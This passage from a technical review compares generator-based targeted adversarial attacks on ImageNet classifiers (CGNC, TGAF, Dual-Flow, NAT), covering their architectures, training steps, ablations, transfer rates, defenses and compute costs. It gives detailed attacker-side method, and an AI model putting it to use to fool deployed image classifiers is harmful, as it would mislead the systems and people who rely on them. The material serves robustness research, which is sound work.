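By this count, the five CGNC generators need half as many passes as the twenty C-GSP generators. Both options are near the low end of the range from one training run to 1,000. The training time and storage needed for all of ImageNet, which *Everywhere Attack* describes as still prohibitive, are manageable for an attacker with several graphics cards. With twenty cards, the surrogate passes for all the C-GSP generators would take about two days. The finished generators would occupy around 600 megabytes.

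Compared with training one generator for ten epochs on all 1,000 classes, splitting the classes among twenty generators groups each class with fewer others, gives it a larger share of a network's weights and provides twenty times as many training images for it. Any of these could account for an improvement, so the success of the twenty generators does not show why a single one is weaker. Training one generator on all 1,000 classes for 200 epochs would be a useful comparison, because it would use the same 256 million passes as the twenty C-GSP generators and give each class the same number of images. If that generator performed equally well, attackers could get the same strength by training one generator for longer, without dividing the classes.

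## Giving the generator a richer description of the target class

C-GSP's generator receives the target class as a one-hot vector, which carries no information about the class's appearance. Splitting the classes among several generators, or training one generator for longer, doesn't change this input. Three newer shared generators take their description of the class from a large model pretrained on captioned images. CGNC uses a text embedding, TGAF uses a small two-dimensional tensor, and Dual-Flow adapts a complete text-to-image model.

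The CGNC paper argues that a generator given only a one-hot condition learns the surrogate's own class boundaries, a problem the TTP paper had attributed to the loss. CGNC, TGAF and Dual-Flow all keep ordinary cross-entropy and instead change the generator's input.

With a fixed list of classes, a better description may not help. A one-hot vector selects one column of the first layer's weights in C-GSP's mapping network, and training can set that column to any values, including those of a text embedding. A ready-made description provides a useful arrangement of the classes from the start, but a wide enough mapping network could learn the same arrangement. Ablations show the value of the description better than overall success rates do, because each new method also changes the network or the training.

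### CGNC: a sentence about the class

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. The vector for "sea lion" therefore reflects something of what sea lions look like. CGNC uses only the text network:

1. Put the class name into the sentence "a photo of a {class}" and run CLIP's text network on it to get a vector e of 512 numbers.
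2. Pass e through a few fully connected layers, which Fang and colleagues call a purifier, to reduce it to 16 numbers.
3. Run the image through the first encoder layers, copy the 16 numbers to every position of the feature maps and stack them on top. Shrink the stack, add the 16 maps again, and repeat this several times.
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image with a decoder that also receives the full vector e through cross-attention layers.
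5. Multiply tanh of the output by ε to get the perturbation.

C-GSP also has a mapping network and copies its output to every position, but it does so only once. Cross-attention is new here. With z for the decoder's features and W_q, W_k and W_v for matrices of trainable weights, the formula is

Q = zW_q, K = eW_k, V = eW_v,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V,

where d is the length of each row of Q and K. The softmax turns the match between each row of Q (a query) and each row of K (a key) into weights that add up to 1. The output is the average of the rows of V with those weights. If e had one row for each word, different parts of the image could draw on different words.

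In CGNC, however, e is a single vector for the whole sentence, so K and V have only one row per image. A softmax over one number is always 1, so the formula as written gives every position the same output V, whatever the photograph contains. This is the kind of class-dependent shift that MANc and ESMA use, and its main effect would be to reintroduce the class information near the generator's output. The published code may be more elaborate than the formula.

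Training follows C-GSP's procedure, except that each step also perturbs an altered copy of every image. Fang and colleagues then removed the new parts one at a time, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. These are the success rates on four unseen classifiers:

| Version of CGNC | VGG-16 (%) | GoogLeNet (%) | Inception-v3 (%) | DenseNet-201 (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot vector, no cross-attention | 56.6 | 51.1 | 47.4 | 74.7 | 57.4 |
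| Text embedding, no cross-attention | 56.6 | 54.3 | 49.7 | 76.0 | 59.2 |
| Text embedding and cross-attention | 63.4 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 82.7 | 65.4 |

Replacing the one-hot vector with text added 1.7 points, and cross-attention added another 6.3. Fang and colleagues conclude that cross-attention makes better use of the text. But they did not test cross-attention with a trainable vector for each class instead of text, so the 6.3 points could also come from the extra layers or from supplying the class a second time.

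The one-hot version of CGNC, the most basic in the table, averages 51.7% on VGG-16, GoogLeNet and Inception-v3, compared with 41.8% for C-GSP and 59.7% for the full CGNC. More than half of CGNC's lead over C-GSP on these classifiers therefore comes from something other than text or cross-attention. The altered copies are a likely cause, since they raised TTP's success rate against VGG-16 by 15 points.

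Text has a practical advantage over TTP's approach because the attacker needs no photographs of the target class. Fang and colleagues also trained CGNC on MS-COCO photographs and on comic book pictures. Its success rate when transferring attacks from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 fell, more with the comics than with the photographs, but stayed well above C-GSP's.

Class names can be ambiguous, though. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. CGNC's template gives both the same sentence, so the generator would produce the same perturbation for both unless the attacker reworded one of the names.

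### TGAF: a compressed picture of the class

Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Target Label Conditioning in Adversarial Attacks*, argue that a text embedding still lacks the spatial layout of a picture. They compared perturbations from C-GSP and CGNC and found that those for "barometer" lacked the pointer and scale markings, while those for "fig" were concentrated along the edges of the image. They concluded that transfer depends on both the quality of the target's features (how complete they are) and their quantity (how much of the image they cover).

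Two demonstrations support this. When Liu and colleagues covered the buttons in a photograph of a trench coat, ResNet-152's confidence in "trench coat" fell from 1.0 to 0.15, and the model classified the image as "lab coat" instead. When they added more sea lion patches to a picture, confidence in "sea lion" rose from 0.87 to 0.99. Each demonstration uses a single picture, so they illustrate the idea but don't measure how much it matters. A test on 1,000 images compared the features of each perturbation with the average features of real photographs of the target class. The cosine similarity was 0.67 for TGAF, compared with 0.61 and 0.63 for the two older generators, a fairly small difference.

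TGAF gets its spatial description from Stable Diffusion 2, a public text-to-image model. The model first builds a picture in compressed form, as four grids of 64 by 64 numbers, and a decoder then turns the grids into pixels. TGAF stops before that decoder and uses the grids themselves:

1. Give Stable Diffusion a prompt with the name of the class and a short description, and save the resulting grids. The attacker does this once per class, before training.
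2. Resize the grids to a quarter of the image's height and width.
3. Encode the image into feature maps of the same height and width.
4. Stack the grids on the feature maps and mix them with a convolution that works on one position at a time.
5. Pass the result through attention layers. Self-attention lets each position of the image draw on all the others, and cross-attention lets it draw on positions in the class grids.
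6. Decode the result into a perturbation, using tanh to keep it within the budget.

Here the cross-attention has thousands of keys, one for each position in the grids. When the network draws a barometer's rim in one part of the image, that part can attend to the grid positions that represent the rim.

CAG stored a grid of numbers for every class in 2020, which Liu and colleagues overlook when they describe earlier methods as always encoding the label in one dimension. CAG learned its grids from the surrogates' gradients, while TGAF's come from a separate model trained to generate images of the class. Comparing the two kinds of grid would have shown whether that separate model is necessary.

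TGAF also masks its perturbations during training. At each step it divides the perturbation into a three-by-three grid, with rows and columns of random sizes, and sets two of the nine blocks to zero. The generator then has to put recognisable features of the class in several places, as with TTAA's random deletions.

### How much each part of TGAF contributes

In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Liu and colleagues replaced the grids with CGNC's text embeddings. The version published in 2026 leaves this test out and adds tests of the fusion layers. Together they give the following transfer averages:

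| Version of TGAF | From Inception-v3 (%) | From ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 68.9 | 64.3 |
| Text embedding instead of grids | 62.7 | 59.9 |
| CGNC's masks instead of TGAF's | 59.7 | Not reported |
| No masks | Not reported | 60.0 |
| No convolution that mixes in the grids | Not reported | 61.6 |
| No attention layers | Not reported | 52.2 |

The grids add 6.3 points with Inception-v3 as surrogate and 4.3 with ResNet-152, a larger gain than text gave CGNC. The attention layers add 12 points, and without them TGAF falls below CGNC's 58.4%, even with its grids and masks. As with CGNC, how the network mixes in the description seems to matter more than the description itself, although attention layers also make a network more powerful in general.

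Switching from grids to text embeddings both removes the spatial layout and replaces Stable Diffusion's knowledge of the class with CLIP's. To test the effect of the layout alone, Liu and colleagues could have shuffled the positions in each grid, which would have kept all the values but destroyed the layout.

The masks need careful tuning. With a grid of two rows and two columns, masking two blocks removes about half of the perturbation, and the transfer average from ResNet-152 drops to 56.9%, which is worse than with no masking. With four rows and four columns, the average is 63.5%, close to the 64.3% of the standard setting. CGNC uses masks only when it specialises in one class, and according to Liu and colleagues, its blocks have fixed sizes and positions. TGAF was tested with such masks on Inception-v3 but without masks on ResNet-152, so it is unclear whether CGNC's masks help TGAF.

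TGAF's perturbations are slightly more visible than CGNC's on three of the four image-quality measures that Liu and colleagues report, but the differences are small compared with the gain in transfer. On LPIPS, for example, which estimates how different two images look to a person, TGAF scores 0.199 and CGNC 0.186.

### Dual-Flow: out towards noise and back towards the class

Dual-Flow uses Stable Diffusion as the generator. We can describe what a diffusion model has learned as a velocity v(x, t), where t measures how noisy the image x is, from 0 for a clean picture to 1 for pure noise, and v gives the direction and speed at which the image should change as t changes. Following the velocity as t increases from 0 takes a photograph towards noise, and following it as t decreases leads back to a picture.

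Chen and colleagues go a quarter of the way up, to t = 0.25, with the original model. They then come back down with a version that they have trained to aim for the target class. Each direction takes six steps, so the step size δ is 0.25 / 6, or about 0.042:

x_{t+δ} = x_t + δ · v_φ(x_t, t, ∅) on the way out,

x_{t−δ} = x_t − δ · v_θ(x_t, t, c) on the way back.

The subscript φ denotes the original weights and θ the trained ones. The symbol ∅ means the model receives no description during the outward pass. If both passes used the same velocity, the return pass would roughly undo the outward one and recover the photograph. After the last step, Dual-Flow clips each pixel value to within ε of the original.

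The attacker adapts the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps each weight matrix W fixed, trains only two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product, BA, to W. Chen and colleagues use a rank of 16, so B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows. For a layer that maps 1,000 numbers to 1,000 numbers, the attacker trains 32,000 values instead of a million.

The sentence "a photo of a {class}" specifies the target class and enters through Stable Diffusion's existing cross-attention layers. These layers receive a separate vector for each word or part of a word, so the softmax can distribute attention over several keys. They have already learned which visual features go with which words, whereas CGNC has to learn from the surrogate's gradients how to use its text embedding.

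### Training the way back

To train v_θ, the attacker needs examples of the images it will meet at each noise level. Those images depend on the steps that v_θ has already taken, and these change during training. Chen and colleagues' solution, which they call cascading distribution shift training, is to train along the path itself:

1. Take a photograph, draw a target class c, and follow the six steps out with the original model.
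2. From the current image x_t, take one step back with v_θ to get x_{t−δ}.
3. Estimate where the path will end by continuing in a straight line from x_t: x̂₀ = x_t − t · v_θ(x_t, t, c).
4. Clip x̂₀ to within the budget, run the surrogate on it and compute the cross-entropy for c.
5. Update θ, then return to the second operation from x_{t−δ}, until t reaches 0.

Each photograph therefore leads to six updates. The first estimate covers the whole distance in a straight line and is rough, but later estimates become more accurate. Each step starts from the point the trained flow has just reached, so the images the flow receives in training resemble those it will receive in an attack.

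Chen and colleagues also prove that an update at one step does not make the next step worse, provided that the steps are small and all the functions are smooth. Write L_t for the loss computed from x̂₀ at noise level t, and η for the size of the update. Updating θ at level t changes the loss at the next level by about

−η ∇L_{t−δ} · ∇L_t.

When δ is small, the two gradients are almost the same, so their product is positive and the loss falls or stays level. This makes it reasonable to expect the updates to reinforce one another, but it does not prove that they do with only six steps and non-smooth clipping. The argument also applies only to the surrogate's loss, not to transfer.

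The experiments support the design more strongly than the proof does. With ResNet-152 as surrogate, Chen and colleagues compared it with three alternatives. For the two that add random noise, the table gives the better of two ways of running them:

| How the attacker trains the way back | Surrogate (%) | Transfer average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Along the path, no random noise | 92.4 | 70.8 |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving the original model's path | 86.8 | 56.1 |
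| Along the path, starting from a photograph with random noise added | 74.6 | 46.0 |
| At a random noise level, with noise added directly to the photograph | 55.4 | 33.0 |

The last method trains only on ordinary photographs with noise. During an attack, the flow processes images that its earlier steps have already altered, and errors build up. Taking more steps made this version worse but steadily improved both versions that train along the path.

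The version in the second row, which keeps the perturbation small with a penalty instead of clipping during training, scored 14.7 points lower. Clipping works better here even though it blocks some gradients, a problem C-GSP avoids by using tanh. Chen and colleagues do not report a version with tanh.

Chen and colleagues' tests also show how much the perturbation budget constrains the attack. Before clipping, the output keeps the original photograph's layout and colours but looks much more like the target class. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, unseen classifiers assign these unclipped images to the target class 94% of the time on average, compared with 74% after clipping. When they gave the classifiers only the perturbations, stretched to the full range of pixel values, the average rate of assignment to the target class was 72% for Dual-Flow and 14% for CGNC. CGNC's perturbations mostly repeat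 small patterns, while Dual-Flow's show more of the whole object.

None of these tests varies the description of the class. Chen and colleagues don't report results from using a one-hot vector instead of text, or from starting with an untrained network of the same size. Dual-Flow's strength may therefore come from its text condition, what Stable Diffusion has learned about images, the size of the network or its repeated steps.

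The training schedule suggests that pretraining matters a great deal. Dual-Flow trained for 50,000 steps with eight images each, which is at most 400,000 images, or 50,000 for each of its eight classes. CGNC's ten epochs on ImageNet give it 1.6 million per class. If too little training per class weakens shared generators, the effect should be smaller for a model already trained to generate those classes, but Chen and colleagues did not test larger sets of classes.

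### Results on ordinary classifiers

All three papers use the eight-class protocol. The table adds C-GSP, with the scores that Yang and colleagues reported, and the iterative attack from *Everywhere Attack*, which Liu and colleagues ran in its strongest version:

| Attack | Inception-v3 as surrogate: itself (%) | Transfer average (%) | ResNet-152 as surrogate: itself (%) | Transfer average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
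| Everywhere (iterative) | 99.3 | 42.4 | 97.7 | 54.7 |
| C-GSP | 93.4 | 51.1 | 93.2 | 47.0 |
| CGNC | 96.0 | 52.8 | 95.9 | 58.4 |
| TGAF | 98.2 | 68.9 | 97.8 | 64.3 |
| Dual-Flow | 90.1 | 74.0 | 92.4 | 70.8 |

Of the five attacks, Dual-Flow has the lowest success rate on the surrogates and the highest on unseen classifiers. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, its average success rate on unseen classifiers is 16 points lower than on the surrogate, compared with 29 points lower for TGAF and 43 for CGNC. The smaller drop is consistent with Dual-Flow relying less on features specific to the surrogate.

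Dual-Flow has a higher average success rate than TGAF, but the gap varies widely with the model attacked. When attacks are transferred from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152, Dual-Flow succeeds on 77.1% of attempts and TGAF on 61.9%, but TGAF does better against VGG-16, by 70.6% to 67.1%. The two papers do not compare the methods directly, but they report almost identical scores for CGNC, so it is reasonable to put their results in one table.

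With Inception-v3, CGNC leads C-GSP by only 1.7 points here. Fang and colleagues report a lead of 10.1 points because C-GSP scored lower in their comparison. With ResNet-152, CGNC is clearly ahead in both sets of figures.

The choice of 1,000 test images makes little difference. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, where Dual-Flow averaged 73.0% from Inception-v3 and 70.9% from ResNet-152, compared with 54.1% and 58.8% for CGNC.

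Iterative attacks have also improved. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Everywhere's transfer average is about 13 times that of the Logit attack. With ResNet-152, Everywhere beats C-GSP by almost 8 points and comes within 4 points of CGNC. TGAF and Dual-Flow therefore still transfer far better than iterative attacks, but not every shared generator does.

Liu and colleagues also tested three classifiers that rely wholly or partly on attention, whereas both surrogates are convolutional networks. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, C-GSP averaged 27.8% on these classifiers, CGNC 35.1% and TGAF 46.3%. With ResNet-152, TGAF led CGNC by only 3.8 points. The convolution that mixes TGAF's grids with the image may be part of the reason, because removing it slightly improved the results on these three classifiers.

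### Results on classifiers built to resist

The three papers use the same six "robustly trained" classifiers, which are of two kinds. Two are Inception networks that had adversarial training. The other four are versions of ResNet-50 whose training included stylised or heavily altered pictures, which makes them more tolerant of unusual images but does not specifically prepare them for attacks. Separating the two kinds gives these average success rates:

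| Attack | Adversarially trained, from Inception-v3 (%) | Other four, from Inception-v3 (%) | Adversarially trained, from ResNet-152 (%) | Other four, from ResNet-152 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-GSP | 19.2 | 26.8 | 15.3 | 46.4 |
| CGNC | 23.5 | 31.2 | 24.5 | 64.4 |
| TGAF | 37.3 | 49.6 | 30.2 | 69.9 |
| Dual-Flow | About 54 | 66.6 | 49.3 | 75.8 |

Dual-Flow's success rate across all six victims averages 62.3% with Inception-v3 as surrogate and 66.9% with ResNet-152. Four of the six belong to the same family as ResNet-152, which makes transfer from that surrogate easier. CGNC succeeds on 84.1% of attempts against one of these four, a higher rate than against five of its six ordinary victims. The two adversarially trained networks are a harder test, and Dual-Flow roughly doubles CGNC's success rate against them with either surrogate.

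Even this is mild resistance. None of the papers tests a classifier like the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that held TTP to 0.56%, so it is unknown whether a richer description helps against the strongest adversarial training.

Defenders can also process the image before classifying it. With Inception-v3 as surrogate and DenseNet-121 as victim, a Gaussian blur reduced Dual-Flow's success rate from 82.6% to 53.0%, and CGNC's from about 63% to 28.3%. TGAF was less robust to blurring. Against VGG-16, a Gaussian blur cut its lead over CGNC from 18 points to 2.5, though it still led by 15 points after a median filter.

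DiffPure adds noise to an image and has a diffusion model rebuild it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this defense reduced TGAF's success rate to below 1% on all ten classifiers, including the surrogate. They point out that rebuilding also damages the photograph, so the classifier may still give a wrong answer other than the one the attacker chose. Chen and colleagues do not report a test of Dual-Flow against DiffPure.

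### What the outside model costs

CGNC and TGAF run their outside models only once per class, and each perturbation still takes one pass through a single generator. A text embedding takes 2 kilobytes as 32-bit numbers and TGAF's grids take 66 kilobytes, so all 1,000 ImageNet classes take 2 and 66 megabytes respectively. TGAF's self-attention adds some work because it compares every position with every other. An image 224 pixels wide has 56 by 56 positions at that stage, so each attention layer makes almost 10 million comparisons.

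Dual-Flow runs the diffusion model twelve times for every perturbation, six times in the forward direction and six in reverse. The download page for the trained weights, Hugging Face's *LoRA Weights for Dual-Flow*, lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base model. Stable Diffusion's main network has about 860 million parameters, roughly 110 times as many as GAP's generator, and takes up 1.7 gigabytes when stored as 16-bit numbers. One set of LoRA weights per surrogate covers all eight target classes.

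None of the three papers gives running times, but the earlier model of running time allows a rough estimate. Suppose one pass through the diffusion network takes 50 milliseconds. Dual-Flow's twelve passes would then take 600 milliseconds, compared with 15 for C-GSP and 3,900 for the 300-step Logit attack. Dual-Flow would be slower than the Logit attack only if a pass took more than 325 milliseconds.

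An attacker with many target classes can avoid almost half of this computation. The steps on the way out don't depend on the target class and involve no randomness, so the attacker can compute them once per photograph and reuse the result for every target. The full audit described earlier then takes about 6 million passes instead of 12 million. At 50 milliseconds each, that is about three and a half days, compared with four hours for a C-GSP generator and 45 days for the Logit attack.

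Training time is harder to estimate, because it is unclear whether Chen and colleagues' 50,000 steps are single updates or complete journeys with six updates each. If a backward pass takes as long as two forward passes, the diffusion passes would take about 22 hours if the steps are updates and five and a half days if they are journeys. Both estimates are for eight classes on one card and exclude the surrogate. Dual-Flow may therefore take no longer to train than CGNC, whose surrogate passes alone take almost four days at the speed assumed earlier. Dual-Flow's extra computation is mainly in generating each perturbation.

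The later method *AdvFM* (2026) also attacks by changing a flow model's velocity, but it computes the change with gradient steps while generating each adversarial image, so it does not keep the advantage of training once.

All three shared generators also depend on the outside model having learned the target class. CLIP and Stable Diffusion were trained on many pictures of sea lions, but neither is likely to have learned the face of a private person or a company's internal product code. A one-hot vector, by contrast, works equally well for any label the surrogate has. For classes that are easier to show than to name, the attacker could supply an example image instead. Wang and colleagues describe one generator that gets its information about the target from an additional image.

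## Adapting a shared generator to one class

An attacker can fine-tune a trained shared generator into a single-target specialist by fixing its class input to, say, "sea lion" and training it a little longer. The specialist starts from what the generator has learned about perturbing photographs, so it should need less training than a generator built from scratch. Fang and colleagues tried this with CGNC, and Chen and colleagues with Dual-Flow. Their results also help to estimate how much attack strength a generator loses by being shared, because each specialist has the same architecture and surrogate as the shared generator it came from.

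### Masked fine-tuning

In the plain version, the attacker keeps the shared generator's loss but trains on one fixed target class instead of drawing classes at random. Fang and colleagues trained each CGNC specialist this way for five more epochs at the same learning rate. The average success rate rose, but for some classes it barely changed or fell. They attribute this to overfitting, partly because the perturbation sometimes concentrates on a few regions of the image. A strong pattern in one corner may be enough to make the surrogate predict the target class, but another classifier may give that corner less weight.

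Their remedy, masked fine-tuning, hides random patches of the perturbation d before the surrogate sees the image:

x′ = x + M · d.

The mask M is 0 inside the hidden patches and 1 elsewhere, and it multiplies the perturbation pixel by pixel. CGNC's mask ratio of 0.2 removes about a fifth of the perturbation. The mask applies only during training, so the finished specialist perturbs the whole image.

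If the generator draws its pattern in only one patch, the mask hides that patch about 20% of the time, and the loss is then high. If it draws the pattern in two patches, the mask hides both only about 4% of the time. Spreading the pattern across the image therefore lowers the average loss.

Fang and colleagues compared the two kinds of fine-tuning on each of the eight standard classes. These are the average success rates over the six unseen classifiers:

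| Target class | Inception-v3: shared (%) | Plain (%) | Masked (%) | ResNet-152: shared (%) | Plain (%) | Masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea lion | 64.3 | 70.2 | 81.6 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 78.4 |
| Barometer | 46.2 | 61.7 | 72.2 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 63.3 |
| Swing | 47.8 | 72.4 | 81.8 | 60.1 | 71.6 | 76.1 |
| Pickelhaube (a spiked helmet) | 38.8 | 48.3 | 52.4 | 51.0 | 45.8 | 56.5 |
| Fig | 60.3 | 64.4 | 77.5 | 60.6 | 70.8 | 78.4 |
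| Combination lock | 52.7 | 68.1 | 73.1 | 54.8 | 59.3 | 64.2 |
| Hand-held computer | 51.1 | 42.7 | 49.1 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 49.7 |
| Rock python | 61.6 | 56.0 | 72.2 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 84.2 |
| **Mean** | **52.8** | **60.5** | **70.0** | **58.4** | **62.4** | **68.8** |

Plain fine-tuning lowered the success rate in five of the 16 cases. Masked fine-tuning beat plain fine-tuning in all 16 and beat the shared generator in 15. The shared generator did better only for "hand-held computer" with Inception-v3 as surrogate.

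The masks clearly help, but the evidence for overfitting is indirect. Fang and colleagues do not report the plain specialists' success rates against the surrogate. If those rates rose for "rock python" while transfer fell, overfitting would be the obvious explanation.

The masked specialists also compare well with generators trained for one class from the start. DGTA-PI, the strongest of these in the comparison, averaged 52.8% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 65.4% with ResNet-152. The specialists lead it by 17.2 and 3.4 points, and they need no photographs of the target class. Fang and colleagues give the first lead as 15.36 points, which matches an average that includes the surrogate. With ResNet-152, DGTA-PI did slightly better on two of the six victims, VGG-16 and Inception-ResNet-v2.

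### The claimed saving of over 100 epochs

For eight classes, CGNC needs 10 epochs of shared training and 5 for each specialist:

10 + 8 × 5 = 50 epochs.

Fang and colleagues write that this saves more than 100 epochs compared with "the typical experimental setup" of single-target methods, citing TTP and DGTA-PI. TTP's generators trained for 20 epochs each, so eight of them take 160 epochs and the saving is 110. Feng and colleagues give no number of epochs for DGTA-PI, so the claim depends on TTP's 20. If ten epochs were enough for a single-target generator, the saving would shrink to 30, and below 6.25 epochs per class it would disappear.

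An epoch also covers about 1.28 million images for CGNC but 50,000 for the TTP generators in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, so CGNC's 50 epochs process 64 million images and TTP's 160 epochs process 8 million. Training CGNC and its specialists takes about five times as much computation as training eight TTP generators on their original schedule, measured in passes through the surrogate, including those for altered copies.

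The saving would be real for single-target generators trained for 20 epochs on all of ImageNet, which Fang and colleagues seem to assume. The following table shows both ways of counting. It assumes that the shared generator always trains for ten epochs and that fine-tuning uses altered copies as shared training does:

| Target classes | CGNC with a specialist for every class (epochs) | Training from scratch, 20 epochs per class (epochs) | CGNC with specialists (surrogate passes) | TTP on its original schedule (surrogate passes) |
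|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 160 | 128 million | 24 million |
| 100 | 510 | 2,000 | 1.3 billion | 300 million |
| 1,000 | 5,010 | 20,000 | 12.8 billion | 3 billion |

With 1,000 classes, the specialists account for 5,000 of the 5,010 epochs. The total again grows in proportion to the number of classes, and fine-tuning each specialist for 5 epochs instead of training it for 20 reduces the total by at most a factor of four. At 13 milliseconds per pass, training a full set of specialists would take more than five years on one card.

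Fine-tuning makes more sense for an attacker who wants many classes but cares especially about a few. The attacker can cover the whole list with one shared generator and fine-tune a copy for each class that needs a stronger attack. Fine-tuning each copy takes 12.8 million passes, or 46 hours, while training a TTP generator from scratch takes 3 million, or about 11 hours, so CGNC's fine-tuning is a slower way to get a single-target generator. The attacker can use the shared generator in the meantime. Fewer than five epochs of fine-tuning might be enough, but Fang and colleagues do not report results for shorter runs.

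### Dual-Flow's cheaper specialists

Chen and colleagues used much less data, training each Dual-Flow specialist for 10,000 steps with four images each:

| Stage | Steps | Images per step | Images in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training for eight classes | 50,000 | 8 | 400,000 |
| One specialist | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 |
| Eight specialists | 80,000 | 4 | 320,000 |

Dual-Flow's eight specialists take 60% more training steps than its shared model but process 20% fewer images. Each specialist uses a tenth as many images as the shared model did, whereas a CGNC specialist uses half as many as CGNC's shared model. Training Dual-Flow specialists for 1,000 classes would mean processing 40 million images, fewer than CGNC needs for eight classes, although each image requires several passes through a large diffusion model.

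Chen and colleagues also used masks, with hidden squares at random positions. They restored the original photograph inside the squares before clipping each estimate of the final image. They did not report a comparison with plain fine-tuning.

The specialists improved on the shared model by less than CGNC's did, with a gain of only 2.8 points from Inception-v3. For ResNet-152, Chen and colleagues print a rise from 70.76% to 76.12%, but the second figure includes the 93.65% success rate on the surrogate, while the first does not. The six victims alone give

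(72.25 + 74.35 + 58.44 + 87.61 + 75.45 + 71.11) / 6 = 73.2%.

The gain is therefore 2.4 points instead of the 5.4 that the printed averages imply.

Even without fine-tuning, the shared Dual-Flow model transfers better than CGNC's specialised generators, by 4.0 points with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and 1.9 with ResNet-152. The gap is larger on the two adversarially trained classifiers. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, specialising raises CGNC's average success rate on them from 24.5% to 32.6%, while Dual-Flow reaches 49.3%. An attacker with a weak shared generator may gain more by replacing it with a better one than by specialising it.

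### What sharing costs in strength

If specialising were the only change, the gain from fine-tuning would measure what the generator had lost by serving eight classes:

| Generator and surrogate | Shared (%) | Masked specialists (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CGNC, Inception-v3 | 52.8 | 70.0 | 17.2 |
| CGNC, ResNet-152 | 58.4 | 68.8 | 10.4 |
| Dual-Flow, Inception-v3 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 2.8 |
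| Dual-Flow, ResNet-152 | 70.8 | 73.2 | 2.4 |

But the specialists also had masks and extra training. For CGNC, the masks account for more than half of the gain. Fine-tuning alone added 7.7 points with Inception-v3 and 4.0 with ResNet-152, and the masks added another 9.5 and 6.5.

Masks do not require a fixed class, and using them during shared training raised TGAF's transfer average by 4.3 points. The shared CGNC would probably also have gained some of the 6.5 points that masks added with ResNet-152. The rest may come from masks preventing the overfitting that fine-tuning on one class can cause. If so, fine-tuning without masks understates the benefit of specialising.

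The effect of the extra training is harder to isolate. A CGNC specialist received five epochs on its own class on top of the 1.25 from shared training, for a total of 6.25, five times as many as before. More training data helps this generator. Going from half of ImageNet to all of it added 12.6 points with ResNet-152, more than masked fine-tuning added. New photographs probably help more than repeated passes over the same ones, but the extra passes could still explain much of the specialist's improvement.

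A fairer test would train one shared CGNC on the eight classes for 50 epochs, with masks. Each class would receive 50 / 8 = 6.25 epochs, as many as a specialist has had, and the total computation would equal that of the shared generator and its eight specialists. If the 50-epoch generator reached about 70%, sharing among eight classes would reduce performance very little, and the attacker could store one network instead of eight. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report such a test.

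Dual-Flow's small gains may mean that a large pretrained model loses little by sharing, but its specialists also received much less extra training than Fang and colleagues' did. Fine-tuning added only 40,000 images per class to the roughly 50,000 from shared training. Chen and colleagues also cut the learning rate by more than half, while Fang and colleagues kept theirs the same. Longer fine-tuning might have produced larger gains.

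For CGNC, a more reasonable estimate of the success rate lost by sharing a generator among eight classes is roughly 4 to 8 points, rather than 10 to 17. Part of that gap probably comes from the extra training, and the gap varies greatly between classes. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, masked fine-tuning raised the success rate for "swing" by 34 points and lowered it by 2 for "hand-held computer".

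The estimate does not extend to longer lists of target classes. A 200-class generator starts out weaker and has had less training on each class, so specialising it might help more. But five epochs might not be enough to undo what it learned for the other 199 classes.

### Combining several specialised generators

A specialist for one class still produces only one perturbation for each image. An attacker who can try several times might want several specialists whose perturbations fail on different images. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, tested a version of this idea for untargeted attacks, training each generator to disturb one neuron of the surrogate. (By "neuron" they mean one channel, or feature map, in a chosen layer.)

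They began by examining LTP, an earlier attack that trains one generator to disturb a whole layer. In VGG-16, about 83% of the layer's 512 neurons hardly changed under the attack. The eight that changed most all responded to similar circular textures, and LTP drew much the same circles on every photograph. NAT instead trains a generator Gⱼ to maximise the change in neuron j alone:

‖fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(Gⱼ(x))‖²,

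where fⱼ is that neuron's feature map.

Training 512 generators fully would have been too expensive. Nakka and Alahi first trained each for 15 minutes on about 3% of ImageNet, which comes to 128 hours in total. They then ranked the generators by how well they transferred to DenseNet-121 and trained the best 40 on the full dataset. With a perturbation budget of 10, they tested these on 41 classifiers. An attack with several attempts counts as a success if any one of them changes the classifier's answer:

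| Victim models | LTP, one attempt (%) | NAT, one attempt (%) | NAT, 10 attempts (%) | NAT, 40 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5 | 84.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
| 7 transformers (based on attention) | 15.5 | 25.0 | 44.9 | 53.5 |
| 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 35.4 | 53.6 | 74.1 | 79.1 |

The generators seem to complement one another. With ten attempts instead of one, the share of images that fooled the transformers rose by 20 percentage points. One generator was best on 23 of the 41 victim classifiers, and others were best on the remaining 18.

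Some improvement is inevitable when an attacker gets ten attempts instead of one. A comparison with ten LTP generators trained from different random starting weights would have shown how much of the improvement comes from giving each generator its own neuron. NAT's lead with a single attempt is better evidence that a narrow objective helps, although choosing the best of 512 generators also contributes to that lead. Nakka and Alahi note that some of their generators may target similar concepts.

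Repeated attempts also require an attacker who can submit several images to the victim. NAT counts any wrong answer as a success, but several specialists for "sea lion" would have to make the victim output that exact label, so NAT's results give only limited reason to expect the same benefit in a targeted attack.

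## Generators that accept classes they were not trained on

Each shared generator described so far trains on a fixed list of target classes, and adding a class normally requires more training. In C-GSP, for example, the weights that represent a class keep their random initial values if that class is never used in training. Sun and colleagues trained C-GSP on 200 ImageNet classes and then used it to target the other 800. Its success rate against its own surrogate was 0.05%, barely above the rate for unaltered photographs.

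A generator can take an example image of the target instead of a label. The attacker supplies this image along with the photograph to alter, and the generator changes the photograph to try to make a classifier respond to it as it does to the example.

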